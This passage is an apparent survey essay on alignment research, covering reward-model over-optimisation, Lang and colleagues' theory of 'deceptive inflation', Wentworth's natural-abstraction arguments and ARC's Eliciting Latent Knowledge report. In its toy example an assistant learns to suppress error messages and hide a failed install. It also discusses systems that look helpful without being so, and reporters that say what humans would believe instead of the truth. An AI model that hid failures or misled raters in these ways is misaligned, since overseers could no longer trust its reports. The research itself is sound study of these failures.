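Enlarging the language model made less difference. The 6-billion-parameter model gained less from optimisation than the 1.2-billion-parameter one, mainly because it started out better, and its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. The KL penalty had much the same effect as stopping training early. It didn't improve the gold score at a given KL divergence from the starting model, although Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their training settings.

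Random error in the proxy can't explain the fall. Suppose the proxy score is true quality plus independent noise, both follow bell curves, and the noise varies as much as quality does. An answer that scores two points above average then has an expected true quality one point above average. The proxy overstates the gain, but higher-scoring answers are still better on average. A decline requires errors that become more common among the answers optimisation favours, as the deceptive 1% do. For example, Gao and colleagues point out that a reward model that has learned to favour long answers may keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps.

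The gold model's score defined quality, so the gold model couldn't be wrong about it. The experiment therefore measured how far a reward model departs from the rating process, and left out any gap between the rating process and what people want. Gao and colleagues call this omission the main limitation of their work, and cite the robot hand as an example of such a gap. They also thought their models were too weak to manipulate a reward model on purpose, and warned that the curves might not hold for models that could.

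These measurements come from the GPT-3 generation, but later work has found the same pattern in newer methods. Some developers now skip the separate reward model and train the language model directly on the comparisons. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that direct training doesn't prevent over-optimisation. The 2022 reinforcement learning curve also fitted these methods when GPT-4 judged quality. A simple quadratic in d fitted about equally well, so the rise and fall in quality is better established than the exact formula.

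Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, asked how much more comparison data helps. They proved a ceiling for a simplified case in which the true quality of each possible answer is an independent draw from a bell curve. With M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, the average gain over the starting model can't exceed roughly

σ × √(2 × min(K, log(pM)))

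Here σ is the standard deviation of true quality, and p is the fraction of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Moving further from the starting model stops helping once K passes about log(pM), because the comparisons don't contain enough information to guide the choice.

Aouad and colleagues also used a model in place of human raters, a gold model with 70 billion parameters, and increased the data from 600 comparisons to 300,000. The best achievable gold score grew in line with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons, though plain log M fitted almost as well. Collecting 500 times as much data raises √(log M) by only about 40%. More ratings do push the peak back, but each further gain takes far more ratings than the last.

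### Raters who see only part of what happened

The robot hand's evaluators lacked information that the simulation contained. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models feedback training in this situation. In the model, a rater compares records of the AI's behaviour, such as log files, forms beliefs about what happened, and tends to prefer the record with the higher expected value under those beliefs. Standard feedback training does not account for the difference between the record and the events, so with unlimited data it produces the policy that looks best to her on average.

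How good a policy looks depends on how good it is and on how the rater misjudges it:

apparent value = true value + average overestimation − average underestimation

Suppose no policy both looks best and is truly best. Feedback training then selects a policy with a higher apparent value and a lower true value than the truly best one. By the equation above, raters must overestimate the selected policy more than the truly best one, underestimate it less, or both. Lang and colleagues call it deceptive inflation when a policy looks better by increasing overestimation, and overjustification when it sacrifices true value while reducing underestimation. They prove that at least one of these must occur if the same events always produce the same record.

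Both failures appear in two toy examples about installing software. In one, an assistant has to install a graphics driver and then a package called CUDA. It can try to install CUDA normally, skip it, or try with a command that discards error messages. If the log doesn't mention CUDA, the rater can't tell whether the assistant skipped the step or hid a failure. If she thinks a hidden failure is unlikely enough, training teaches the assistant to hide errors. Lang and colleagues calculated how suspicious she would have to be to prevent this, and in simulated training the assistant's behaviour switched exactly where they predicted.

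In the other example, a successful installation leaves no message unless the assistant turns on detailed logging, which annoys the rater. If she is too quick to assume that a missing message means the assistant skipped the work, training teaches it to fill the log with detail anyway. Lang and colleagues compare this to a doctoral student who spends a whole meeting with her supervisor proving how hard she worked last week, which leaves no time to plan the next week.

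"Deceptive" here refers to the effect on the rater's beliefs, so the theorem applies even to systems with no intention to deceive. It also concerns the end point of training with unlimited comparisons, not how quickly a real system would get there. Experiments that began in 2024 test whether language models mislead real raters in this way.

### Correcting for what the rater believed

If designers knew what a rater believed she was seeing, they could treat her approval as approval of that. Positive feedback for the robot hand would then count in favour of grasping the ball, not hovering in front of it. Lang and colleagues tested this correction on four versions of their software examples, all of which standard training had failed. The correction led to the truly best policy in three of them, though they attributed one of those successes to luck.

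Even if we know exactly what the rater believes, her feedback may not be enough to work out her preferences. In the CUDA example, a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant suppressed error messages, so her ratings show only an average of how much she values the two cases. A reward function that strongly favours suppressing errors fits her feedback as well as the true one does.

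Lang and Forré developed a more realistic version. They assume that people judge outcomes by a limited set of features, and that an outcome's value is a weighted sum of those features. A person rates an outcome by the features she believes it has. If designers know those beliefs, they can infer the weights from her ratings, then apply them to the features each outcome actually has.

Suppose a reviewer likes working code and hates security vulnerabilities, but misses every vulnerability in the programs she sees. Her ratings don't show how much she dislikes vulnerabilities, and a reward function that favours them would fit her ratings perfectly. Now suppose she notices a vulnerability in another program and rates that program −9, but gives +1 to a program that seems to her the same except for the vulnerability. The vulnerability is then worth −10 to her. If the program she rated +1 also has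 a vulnerability, which she missed, a system that knows this can overrule her rating on the basis of her own values and conclude that the program deserves −9.

The repair needs enough variety in what the reviewer notices. If she never detects a feature that matters, no amount of feedback will show how much it matters. The repair also needs an accurate account of her mistakes, which her ratings can't supply because a reviewer who misses vulnerabilities may give the same ratings as one who doesn't mind them, just as both versions of Alice call.

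Lang and Forré propose to get this account from a very capable AI model. They assume that a linear function can translate the model's internal variables into the reviewer's concepts, citing evidence that language models represent many concepts as directions. They also need a version of the model that makes the reviewer's mistakes. They suggest prompting the model to think like a typical human evaluator, or using a less capable version from earlier in training. They consider this the most speculative part of the plan, because a model may imitate the reviewer's answers without sharing her blind spots internally.

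So the plan requires more than the optimists' premise that a capable model contains human concepts. Designers must also be able to separate what the model represents as true from what a person would believe. Researchers had already drawn this distinction in 2021, between a direct translator and a human simulator.

The problem is easier when the missing information is absent from the record and even a more capable model can't infer it. Designers can then train the reward model only on what the raters saw and later apply it to the full events. Lang and Forré present this case as a good place to begin experiments.

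### The objection that preferences are the wrong target

All of this work assumes that a person wants something definite and that her judgements are imperfect evidence of it. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) rejects this assumption, arguing that people construct preferences from their reasons and values, often when asked to choose. People may have no settled way to trade one value against another, and their preferences change over time and between contexts. A single reward function can't represent such preferences, and there may be no fixed set of them for a general-purpose assistant to match.

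They propose that AI systems should instead meet standards suited to their social roles, such as those of a good assistant, and that the people affected should negotiate these standards. They still accept reward learning for narrow tasks where people are willing to compare everything on a single scale.

Some of the evidence Armstrong and Mindermann collected supports this view. In experiments by Slovic and Tversky, people disagreed about which choices were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. There may be no single answer to what such a person wants apart from her errors, because what counts as an error depends on when you ask her.

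A different target doesn't remove the problem of measurement, though. Suppose people agree that a coding assistant must never hide a failed installation. Somebody still has to judge whether it has followed the rule, and a rater who sees an empty log still can't tell. But an explicit standard does make part of the job easier, because an auditor with access to the commands can search for suppressed error messages without first working out what anybody prefers.

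## 2020: the case that training might find human values by default

In *Alignment By Default* (2020), Wentworth argued that training an AI on a record of what people want might lead it to pursue actual human values, though he accepted that any such record is only a proxy. Developers would add data and computing power, try different designs and keep whatever seemed to work, without needing a breakthrough in alignment. He put the chance of success at about 10%.

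### From a simulated forest to a concept of "tree"

Wentworth imagines a model that tracks every molecule in a group of people. It could predict anything they will do, so their values must be in it somewhere. But its variables describe only molecules. To tell a machine to promote what these people value, someone would first have to specify which patterns of molecules amount to valuing something. Wentworth calls this missing information the embedding of values in the model. Better predictions don't provide it, so he thinks the hard part is pointing at human values, not building a model that contains them.

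Likewise, a molecule-by-molecule simulation of a forest contains every tree, but none of its variables stands for "tree". Yet neural networks trained only to predict often have such a variable, which may be a single neuron or a direction in the activations of a few neurons. This happens with many network designs and datasets.

Wentworth's explanation is that "tree" is a natural abstraction. The exact position of a molecule inside a trunk has a tiny effect on the surrounding air, which the air's random motion soon swamps. Only a small part of the information about a tree helps predict anything far away, and the concept "tree" summarises that part. A system with limited capacity can predict distant events with far less computation by using the summary than by tracking the molecules. Chan, Lang and Jenner (2023), in *Natural Abstractions*, give the example of a mouse running from a cat. The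 mouse needs to know where the cat is and which way it is moving, but not how each hair moves.

Steven Byrnes, another alignment researcher, broadly agreed but thought that the concepts a system learns depend on the learner as well as the world. Brains and image-recognition networks both look for patterns that recur and are localised in space and time. That helps explain why both have a concept of a tree and neither has a ready concept of "head or thumb but not any other body part".

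Wentworth thinks human values could be a natural abstraction even though evolution assembled them from rules of thumb that happened to help our ancestors reproduce. He argues that trees are also a complicated product of evolution, and "tree" is still a natural abstraction. He thinks "human" is one too, and that humans have values in roughly the way trees have branching patterns. He gave a 70% chance that a broad class of systems trained for prediction, including neural networks, would end up with a simple embedding of human values.

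If researchers could find that embedding by inspecting a network, they would basically have solved the alignment problem for that one system. Wentworth wasn't confident that they would recognise it, because nobody knows what kind of mathematical object human values are.

### Data that is good enough, but not too good

The next step is to train the system on feedback, which Wentworth assumes is poor. He thinks this could help. Noisy ratings may be consistent with human values even though raters make systematic mistakes, because there isn't enough clean data to reveal the mistakes. The ratings are also consistent with many other goals, including the rating process. But if the network already has a simple embedding of human values, it can easily use that embedding to predict the ratings well. The system would then use human values as a proxy for the feedback, which is itself a proxy for human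 values.

This requires data that is good enough for the system to pick out human values, but too poor for it to work out how the raters actually produce their ratings. Wentworth says that there may be no level of data quality that meets both conditions.

Suppose, as an invented example, that training favours whichever concept gives the shortest description of the ratings. The description has to identify the concept inside the network and then record the ratings, which takes fewer bits the better the concept predicts them. Suppose also that the rating process takes 200 more bits to identify than the intended concept, and that the two disagree in 2% of cases. The rating process predicts the ratings slightly better, so with enough data it saves more than 200 bits in recording them, and training favours it over the intended concept. Random mistakes in the ratings increase the amount of data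 needed.

| Ratings reversed at random | Bits saved per rating by modelling the rating process | Ratings needed to save 200 bits |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.141 | 1,400 |
| 10% | 0.049 | 4,100 |
| 30% | 0.0096 | 21,000 |

If 10% of ratings were random mistakes, a few dozen ratings would be enough to favor the intended concept over a thousand equally simple concepts unrelated to the ratings. The window would therefore run from a few dozen ratings to about 4,100, beyond which more data would make the outcome worse.

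Wentworth expects that most of the goals developers train on are such bad stand-ins for human values that even a little data would reveal the difference. He hopes developers will try many goals and keep the systems that seem to do roughly what people want. That selection also creates a proxy problem, because it favours systems that look as if they are working, whether or not they are. He considers such deception, intended or not, the most likely way to fail.

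He gave this step a 10–20% chance, assuming the network has a simple embedding of human values. Multiplying by the 70% chance that it does gives 7–14%, consistent with his overall estimate of about 10%. For the long term he suggested perhaps half that, since the first aligned AI would also have to design successors that stay aligned. Success would still be very valuable, because an AI that pursues a basically correct model of human values would try to pass those values on, whereas one that tries to look helpful would design a successor that is even better at looking helpful. But people would have no sure way to tell which kind of AI they had.

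### Concepts that fit the feedback better

One reader objected that a system good enough at prediction to have a concept of human values will also have concepts of what people say about values, probably one for each of several groups. If the feedback consists of what people say, these concepts will match it better than the concept of human values does. There are also more of them, so it is more likely that one of them fits best.

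Wentworth agreed. He wrote that this was why he expected alignment by default to fail even if the natural abstraction hypothesis was true, and that he had based his 10–20% estimate on it. The objection is therefore not a reason to lower that estimate further.

The invented example shows why the objection gets stronger as AI improves. The 200 extra bits reflect the assumption that the network has no convenient concept of how raters behave. If it does have one, and picking it out takes only 10 more bits than picking out the intended concept, the window closes after about 200 ratings instead of 4,100. A superhuman predictor trained on human writing would probably model raters very well.

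Wentworth's partial answer was that natural abstractions are sparse, so few concepts lie very close to any given one. If so, a system using human values might not drift to a slightly better-fitting neighbour. But he also thought that most simple proxies have some other natural concept nearer to them than human values is. If the proxy is what people on Twitter call ethical, for example, the nearest concept probably involves signalling. The reader suggested temporarily removing the network's concepts of what people say before training on feedback, but didn't expect it to work.

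Vanessa Kosoy, who studies the mathematics of learning, saw a solid idea in the argument. If human values can be described briefly in terms of what a network has already learned from unlabelled data, the network needs fewer labelled examples to learn them, or generalises better from the same number. But it still needs some labels and some assumption about how they relate to values, and that assumption can be wrong in all the usual ways.

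### What people value is described in their heads

Later in 2020, Wentworth asked in *The Pointers Problem* what it would mean for an AI to learn someone's values. He imagines an AI that shows a person pictures of possible worlds and asks her to rank them. In one world, a genocide is quietly taking place in an obscure country. The pictures don't draw her attention to it, so she ranks that world as highly as a similar one without a genocide. But she gives low ranks to a few worlds whose news broadcasts show mass graves. The AI may conclude that she prefers genocides to go unreported.

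The obvious remedy is to aim at what she values rather than at her estimate of it, but what she values may not exist. Suppose she wants ghosts to be happy, not merely to believe that they are. Since there are no ghosts, it is unclear what an AI should do to help her.

Nearly everything people value is something they infer rather than observe directly, and ghosts are an extreme case. Our eyes receive light, and we infer from it that there are trees, cars and other people. Statisticians call such inferred quantities latent variables. Wentworth claims that human values are a function of the latent variables in people's own models of the world. Yet people care about the true state of these things. For example, they want a smile to be real, not a fixed grin.

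A person's behaviour may reveal little about such values. She can care about the happiness of people she will never meet and can't affect, but her choices won't show how much. This would be true even if she were perfectly rational, so it is a further problem, on top of the difficulty of separating preferences from mistakes that Armstrong and Mindermann describe.

An AI trying to help her therefore inherits her errors if it plans with her model of the world, but if it plans with a better model of its own, that model may not contain the variables her values depend on. Asking her to rank the AI's possible actions doesn't avoid the problem, because she can't foresee all their effects, and some actions may not fit her model at all. Premodern people, for instance, had no concept of genetic engineering.

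The pointers problem is how to specify which things in the world, or which variables in another model, correspond to the concepts in a person's head. Wentworth called it the main conceptual barrier to alignment. He thought it was solvable for some concepts, because even an alien with a radically different model of the world could notice that you can learn about other trees by examining one.

This led him to clarify that he was fairly confident that the inputs to human values are natural abstractions, since people care about trees, cars and other humans, not about quantum fields or random collections of atoms. He was much less sure that human values are themselves a natural abstraction, because they vary across cultures far more than ideas of what counts as a tree. He said almost everyone had missed this distinction, and conceded that he had explained it poorly. He later said that his 70%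 estimate had been about the inputs, although the 2020 argument refers to an embedding of human values, and he raised the estimate to at least 85%.

The clarification weakens the original argument. If the network has concepts of the things people care about but no concept of human values, feedback has to teach it how people weigh those things against each other. That takes more data, so the window opens later. Wentworth answers that values don't have to be a natural abstraction, as long as they can be described briefly using concepts the network already has.

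Another reader thought an AI would have the concept anyway. Most alien civilisations would know what a sphere is, but few would think of the shape of a human body. But any alien that dealt with humans would soon need that concept. Similarly, an AI that deals with people will need some concept of what they value, even if no other kind of mind would ever form it.

Byrnes agreed that a model trained on human language would learn what people mean by "human values", but he described the popular meaning as a contradictory mess. He would not want to live with an AI that maximised "human values" in the sense used in the average YouTube video. He could imagine a better target, such as the values an ideal philosopher would reach after very long reflection, but he couldn't recognise ten examples of it, so he doubted that it was a natural abstraction. He thought 10% was much too high. If things did go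 well in this way, he expected it to be because people had worked out by trial and error how to choose and point to the right concepts.

### When one mind's concepts translate into another's

The pointers problem would be easier if a person could be sure that her concepts had counterparts in an AI's model. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove when such a guarantee is possible. Their central notion is a natural latent, a variable that meets two conditions with respect to some chosen parts of the world:

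- **Mediation:** anyone who knows the variable learns nothing more about one part by looking at the others. The variable makes the parts independent.
- **Redundancy:** each part alone is enough to work out the variable.

For example, suppose someone flips a biased coin 1,000 times, then another 1,000 times. The parts are the two batches, and the variable is the coin's bias. If you don't know the bias, many heads in the first batch should make you expect many heads in the second. If you know that the coin lands heads 70% of the time, you learn nothing more about the second batch from the first, so the bias satisfies mediation exactly. It satisfies redundancy approximately, because the share of heads in either batch will be within 3 percentage points of 70% about 19 times in 20.

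Other variables meet only one of the conditions. Either batch will almost always show whether the coin favours heads, but knowing this doesn't make the batches independent. A coin that favours heads might land heads 55% or 95% of the time, and the first batch would help you tell which. A complete record of the first batch does make the batches independent, but you can't work it out from the second.

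Wentworth and Lorell first prove that any variable satisfying mediation determines any variable satisfying redundancy. The parts can share information only through the mediating variable. Any fact that each part reveals on its own is shared information, so the mediating variable must contain it. *Stability of natural latents in information theoretic terms* gives a shorter algebraic proof.

The theorem also holds approximately. Suppose every bias from 0 to 1 is equally likely, and you want to know whether heads or tails came up more often in the first batch. After seeing only the second batch, you have an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty left, where a fair coin flip has one bit. Nearly all of that comes from coins close to fair. The theorem guarantees that someone who knows the bias has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the same question.

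The translation result assumes that two agents, Alice and Bob, divide the world into the same two parts and give the same probabilities to everything they might observe in them. It also assumes that each agent has a latent variable that accounts for everything the two parts have in common. Alice can then be certain that her variable is a function of Bob's, whatever his is, if and only if hers is a natural latent.

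Alice might think about the coin's bias while Bob thinks about how the metal is distributed inside the coin. If Bob's variable makes the batches independent, it determines the bias. The bias may not determine the distribution of metal, because many distributions could produce the same bias. If both variables are natural latents, each determines the other. The "only if" part holds because Bob could use the complete record of either batch as his variable, so Alice's variable must be a function of each batch separately, as redundancy requires.

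For a superhuman AI, the most doubtful assumption is that both agents make the same predictions. Small errors in mediation or redundancy weaken the guarantee only by a limited amount. But in the discussion under the forum version of *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell's side acknowledged that the guarantee isn't always robust when the agents' predictions only roughly agree. Another version of the theory can partly avoid this problem. They also withdrew a related proof that was meant to show that a looser, probabilistic kind of natural latent always implies the strict kind, and said the question remains open.

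A reader pointed out that people often care about things that ordinary sensors are far from able to determine. Gao's papier-mâché tree is an example. Photographs from two angles might both fail to show that it is fake, so "real tree" isn't a natural latent over the photographs. It might be a natural latent over pieces cut from the trunk and the branches. Whether the theorem covers a concept therefore depends on what the agents can observe, and raters who work from photographs may not observe enough.

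### How much of the theory is in place

In 2023, Chan, Lang and Jenner reviewed the earlier theory, which was then mostly informal arguments. They wrote out full proofs of two of its theorems and listed what was missing. One objection was that the theorems dealt with infinite distances, whereas useful concepts apply at ordinary ones. For example, the speed of a rotating gear matters to someone standing nearby but not to anyone in another galaxy. Wentworth agreed. The 2025 paper improves on this by giving error bounds for finite examples such as the coin.

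They also objected that the results depend on how you divide the world into parts. Suppose two particles are always on the same side of a line. If you describe the system by the particles' positions, you can infer from either one which side the other particle is on. If you describe it by their centre of mass and the distance between them, that shared information disappears. Physicists use both descriptions. Wentworth replied that physical influence is local, which strongly favours some ways of dividing up the world. His critics remained tentatively sceptical, and the 2025 theorem assumes that the agents agree on the parts.

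Another gap matters more for anyone who wants to find human concepts inside an AI. Information theory measures how much information a variable contains, but not how hard that information is to extract. Encrypting a message loses none of its information, but the result is useless to someone who can't decrypt it. Wentworth agreed with this too and said it was his main focus at the time. The later theorem still guarantees only that a translation from Bob's variable to Alice's exists, and that translation may be impractical to find or compute.

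No theorem showed that different learners converge on the same abstractions, or that natural abstractions are sparse, which Wentworth's reply about neighbouring concepts requires. The 2025 paper gives an informal reason to expect convergence. A natural latent is the smallest variable that mediates between the parts, so a system with limited capacity benefits from using it.

Chan, Lang and Jenner were worried that there had been no major experiments, since Wentworth considered the hypothesis mainly an empirical claim. He said he had run small experiments on networks that read handwritten digits, and that he was trying to reach the right answers quickly, not to produce a defensible proof. Most of the evidence for convergence comes from other researchers' comparisons of trained systems. Even in 2025, a commenter in the forum discussion warned that anyone trying to apply the theory directly to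 language models was probably "very deeply confused" about it.

### Whether a proxy is good enough

Wentworth had already discussed the idea behind alignment by default at the start of 2020, in an exchange with Rohin Shah, then a doctoral student at Berkeley. Shah was optimistic for other reasons. In an August 2019 interview with AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, he guessed a 90% chance that advanced AI would not wipe out humanity by working against it, even without extra effort from people focused on the long-term future. In his Alignment Newsletter, he wrote that he expected AI to improve gradually and researchers to fix problems as they appeared. He also thought that systems ten times more intelligent than people would probably still use concepts people could understand. He put the chance of disaster at 70% if AI instead improved in a sudden jump, though with far less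 confidence.

Shah told Wentworth that alignment methods at first need to work only for systems of about human intelligence, and that people could then improve the methods as the systems improved. He was relatively optimistic about simply training an AI to follow instructions. He expected this to break down in exotic cases or for much more capable systems, but thought such cases would be rare.

Wentworth replied that training an AI to follow instructions gives you a proxy. He accepted that a proxy is probably good enough for many uses, if the scale is small and there are few unusual cases. But he thought that to get an AI that tries to help, rather than one that tries to look helpful, you have to point directly at its concept of human values. He also wanted to be able to inspect its internal data to check that it has this concept and acts on it. He mentioned that, because training is imperfect,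 training on a proxy might happen to produce an AI that pursues human values themselves, which he called plausible even if it sounded "a bit crazy".

Shah doubted that a perfect pointer exists, because he doubted that there is a single right answer to what human values are. He expected training to produce an imperfect pointer, good enough that the AI would do useful work, let people correct it and not try to kill them. If someone suddenly made that AI far more capable, the pointer's errors could do serious harm. But he hoped that people would correct the pointer as capabilities grew, with help from other AI systems.

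Shah's doubt carries more weight given Wentworth's later view that human values may not be a natural abstraction, since there may then be no single concept to point to. But his plan depends on people noticing the pointer's errors while the AI still accepts corrections, and they may miss those errors if the AI has learned to keep bad news out of the pictures.

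## 2021 to 2023: the real thing or what a person would believe

A system that keeps bad news out of the pictures may still have worked out what the bad news is. If people could get it to answer questions truthfully, they wouldn't have to rely on the pictures. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) asked how to train a system to answer truthfully, and they found a way each method they considered could fail. The report came from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a small group Christiano founded after working on human feedback at OpenAI.

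### A diamond, a camera and a reporter

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" uses the example of a diamond in a vault whose defences are too complicated for the owner to operate, so an AI operates them. Its main component, the predictor, takes the video so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. People judge some of these predicted videos, and a second model learns to imitate their judgements. The system then searches many sequences of actions and carries out the one whose predicted video gets the best score.

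Some of these sequences are too complicated for anyone to follow. In one, a thief might put a screen showing the diamond in front of the camera and walk off with the real one. The predicted video would look perfect. Extra cameras would catch crude tricks, but Christiano and his co-authors didn't want to depend on them, because a clever enough plan might fool every camera. The owner would also be in an unstable position if she had to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from her own security system.

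To predict the video correctly, though, the predictor must have taken the screen into account. The report uses the term "latent knowledge" for information like this, which affects a model's predictions but doesn't appear in its output. To extract it, developers would add a reporter, a component that reads the predictor's internal calculations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" If the reporter truthfully answered "no", the owner could reject the plan without understanding how the theft worked.

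The report considers only questions with a clear answer for anyone who could see everything that happened, so the reporter doesn't have to say whether a future is good. Christiano and colleagues think there is a good chance that answering these questions would be enough, because an AI that could tell whether people were really alive and healthy could keep them safe while they worked out the harder questions themselves. This requires less of the AI's concepts than Wentworth's 2020 argument did. He was much more confident that the things people care about, such as diamonds, were natural abstractions than that human values were.

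"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" doesn't define "knowledge" formally. It counts an answer as a failure only if the model understands the question, the answer is plainly wrong, and the model shows it has the right information, for instance by correctly predicting the effects of a theft that it says didn't happen.

### Two reporters with the same score

The obvious way to train a reporter is to begin with easy cases, in which a weak AI runs the vault and any tampering it attempts is clearly visible on the video. People answer questions about what happened, and training adjusts the reporter until it gives the same answers. Developers then hope it will also be truthful about plans nobody can follow.

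To show how this could go wrong, Christiano and his co-authors suppose that the predictor and the owner both reason with Bayes nets. A Bayes net is a set of variables joined by arrows that show which variables depend directly on which others, along with the probabilities for those dependencies. Anyone who knows the values of some variables can use the net to calculate the probabilities of the others' values. The predictor's net might have a variable for every point in the room, whose value is what is at that point. The owner's net has a single variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the vault", "in a robber's pack" and "out of the country".

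Training might then produce either of two reporters:

- **The direct translator** looks through the predictor's points until it finds the diamond, and reports which of the owner's values that location corresponds to.
- **The human simulator** takes only the actions and the video from the predictor. It then works out what the owner would conclude from them.

In the easy cases the owner is always right, so both reporters give the same answers and get a perfect score, and the data can't favour either. Once a stronger AI comes up with the screen, the translator reports that the diamond is gone, while the simulator reports that it is still there. If developers ended up with the simulator and used its answers to choose plans, they would again be rewarding plans that fool the owner.

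A single labelling mistake breaks the tie in favour of the simulator, because the labels record what the owner believed and the simulator models how she forms those beliefs. When she misreads a video, the simulator predicts her wrong answer and training counts it as correct, while the translator gives the right answer and is penalised.

For most of the report, Christiano and his co-authors assume that the labels contain no mistakes. They see several promising ways to remove or tolerate errors, and think the tie may be the more fundamental obstacle. If a training method produced the translator when the labels were perfect, it would also do so with some small number of mistakes.

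### The choice in numbers

The same choice comes up with trees. Suppose someone labels 10,000 pictures, and 50 of them show fakes so convincing that she marks them "tree". A network could explain her labels with the concept "real tree" or with the concept "what a person would call a tree". Suppose that each hypothesis gives its own answer a probability of 99%, which leaves 1% for slips. The two agree about the other 9,950 pictures, so those don't help to choose between them. On each of the 50 fakes, "what a person would call a tree" gives the actual label a probability of 99%, and "real tree" gives it 1%. The labels therefore favour "what a person would call a tree" by

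50 × log₂(0.99 / 0.01) ≈ 330 bits

If training trades fit against simplicity bit for bit, it favors "real tree" only if that hypothesis takes at least 330 fewer bits to specify inside the network. That figure assumes each hypothesis gives its own answer a probability of 99%. At 90%, the gap would be about 160 bits, and at 99.9%, about 500.

Whether "real tree" wins depends on the number of mistakes, not their share of the labels. Each mistake reduces its advantage over its rival by about 6.6 bits, so if it is 100 bits simpler, it still wins with 15 mistakes but loses with 16. That allows one mistake in about 670 labels if there are 10,000 labels, but only one in about 67,000 if there are a million. More labels of the same quality therefore make the wrong concept more likely to win.

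Christiano and colleagues make a similar point about their reporter. If it needs only 10,000 labels, an error rate well below 1 in 10,000 is good enough, but getting a billion labels without a mistake would require an error rate of around one in a billion. They think even this might be possible. Labellers can decline to answer when in doubt, and an AI critic can point out how they might be wrong. Developers might also detect the few labels that determine the outcome, because those labels would have an unusually large effect on the reporter.

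If the developers find and remove all 50 fakes, both concepts fit every remaining label, and training selects the simpler one.

### Which one is simpler

The translator seems simpler at first, because it only has to specify how each of the owner's concepts appears in the predictor's net, while the simulator has to include her whole picture of the world and how she reasons about it. Developers could therefore penalise complexity during training. They could also train a separate reporter for each question, since a translator that only answers questions about diamonds has very little to translate, while a simulator still has to model most of the owner's thinking.

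The difficulty is that the translator's complexity can grow with the predictor, while the simulator's depends only on the owner. The report illustrates this with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die according to how many of their neighbours are alive. The people in this world see only the number of live cells in each large block, and they think in terms of objects that move, flicker or decay. The predictor tracks every cell. A translator has to contain the exact pattern of cells that makes up each kind of object, whereas a simulator needs only the rules for how the objects behave. As the objects get larger, the patterns grow in proportion to the number of cells but the rules grow more slowly, so for large enough objects the simulator is simpler.

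A simulator may also take almost no extra work to build, because a predictor that deals with people probably has a good model of how they judge things, and the reporter could reuse it. The report concentrates on simulators that can't reuse the predictor's model, because a method that only stopped the reporter from reusing that model would not stop it from building its own.

None of this establishes which concept is simpler in a real network. "Real tree" is likely to be simpler if the network already uses a variable for trees and would need a lot of extra machinery to model a labeller's eyesight and knowledge of botany. It is likely to be more complex if the network predicts the world in a very different way and already has a detailed model of labellers.

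### Attempts to break the tie

Christiano and his co-authors work by playing a game in which a builder proposes a training method and a breaker describes a possible world where it would produce a bad reporter. The breaker doesn't have to show that this world is likely. The researchers set this high standard because they worry that a method that works for AI at about human level could fail soon afterwards, with little warning or time to find another. A successful counterexample therefore shows that a method isn't guaranteed to work, but it is little evidence of how often the method would fail in practice.

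One idea is to use labels from someone who knows more than an observer could. A trusted person operates the vault, tries to trick the people watching, and then labels the video herself. Suppose a person could think of 100 weaknesses in the camera's software, and she exploits one of them. An observer who checks a few of the others will see nothing wrong, so a reporter that imitates the observer will contradict her label, while the translator will agree with it.

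However, a better simulator would also get it right. It could check all 100 weaknesses, as a very patient person would, and match every label the operator produced. But it would still be limited to what people understand, so if the AI later exploited some fact about transistors that nobody knows, the simulator would report that all was well.

The builder can reply that AI assistants could teach people about transistors and whatever else the predictor has learned. The breaker answers that this might take too much computation, because training may need far less to find patterns that predict well than any process that has to produce explanations people can follow. The report compares a future version of AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, with a system that could also explain why each protein folds as it does. The second would probably take much more computation to train. People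 would then always understand less than the systems they were questioning.

Another idea uses the order of the predictor's calculations. The predictor must calculate that the thief took the diamond before it can calculate what the final video looks like. The translator can answer after that first step, while the simulator seems to need the whole video. Training could therefore penalise reporters that rely on the later steps.

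But suppose a robber first rigs the camera so that it will always show the diamond, and will steal the diamond only if nobody can detect the theft. Once the camera is rigged, the predictor can predict that the owner will believe the diamond is safe, even though it hasn't yet computed whether the robber will take it. A reporter that stops as soon as it can predict her belief is then faster than one that waits to find out what happens to the diamond, and it gives the wrong answer.

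In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) invited the public to propose methods for eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). Its *Prizes for ELK proposals* offered $5,000 to $50,000 for a method that survived every counterexample published so far. According to *ELK prize results*, ARC received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000. ARC gave prizes for methods that required a new counterexample, so a prize did not mean that a method had solved the problem. Most of the proposals resembled ideas that ARC had already considered.

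One winner proposed that small changes in the world should produce small changes in the reporter's answers. Suppose a thief puts up the screen faster in each of ten thefts. The camera catches the screen going up in the first nine, but in the tenth it goes up between two frames. The tenth theft is almost the same as the ninth, so the translator's answers hardly change, but the simulator's answer flips from "stolen" to "safe", and training could penalise this jump. ARC replied that training can measure only how much the predictor's internal state has changed, which may be a poor guide to how much the world has changed. If the predictor describes the world in something like sentences, adding "not" barely changes its state but greatly changes what it describes.

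Several other winners suggested training reporters for a series of increasingly capable predictors. For a very simple predictor, translation may be the easiest way to answer questions. If each new predictor differs only slightly from the last, updating an honest reporter should be easier than replacing it with a simulator. Alignment Research Center notes that many machine learning researchers are optimistic for a similar reason. Its counterexample is a predictor that at some point starts using a completely new method, giving it little weight at first. The reporter then needs a new translation for that method, and a simulator may be easier to add. The resulting reporter would be honest about some of what the predictor has worked out and tell people what they would believe about the rest. This counterexample depends on sudden changes in how a network makes predictions, which researchers can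 look for during training.

In the original report, Christiano estimates perhaps a 50% chance that a method exists that works in every case, and a 25% chance that major progress would change the outlook within a year.

### Finding the diamond without asking anyone

All of these methods use human answers at some point. Wentworth's February 2022 reply to the report, *What Does the Natural Abstraction Framework Say About ELK*, looks for the diamond in the predictor's model without using labels, so a labeller's mistakes can't pull the search towards what she believes.

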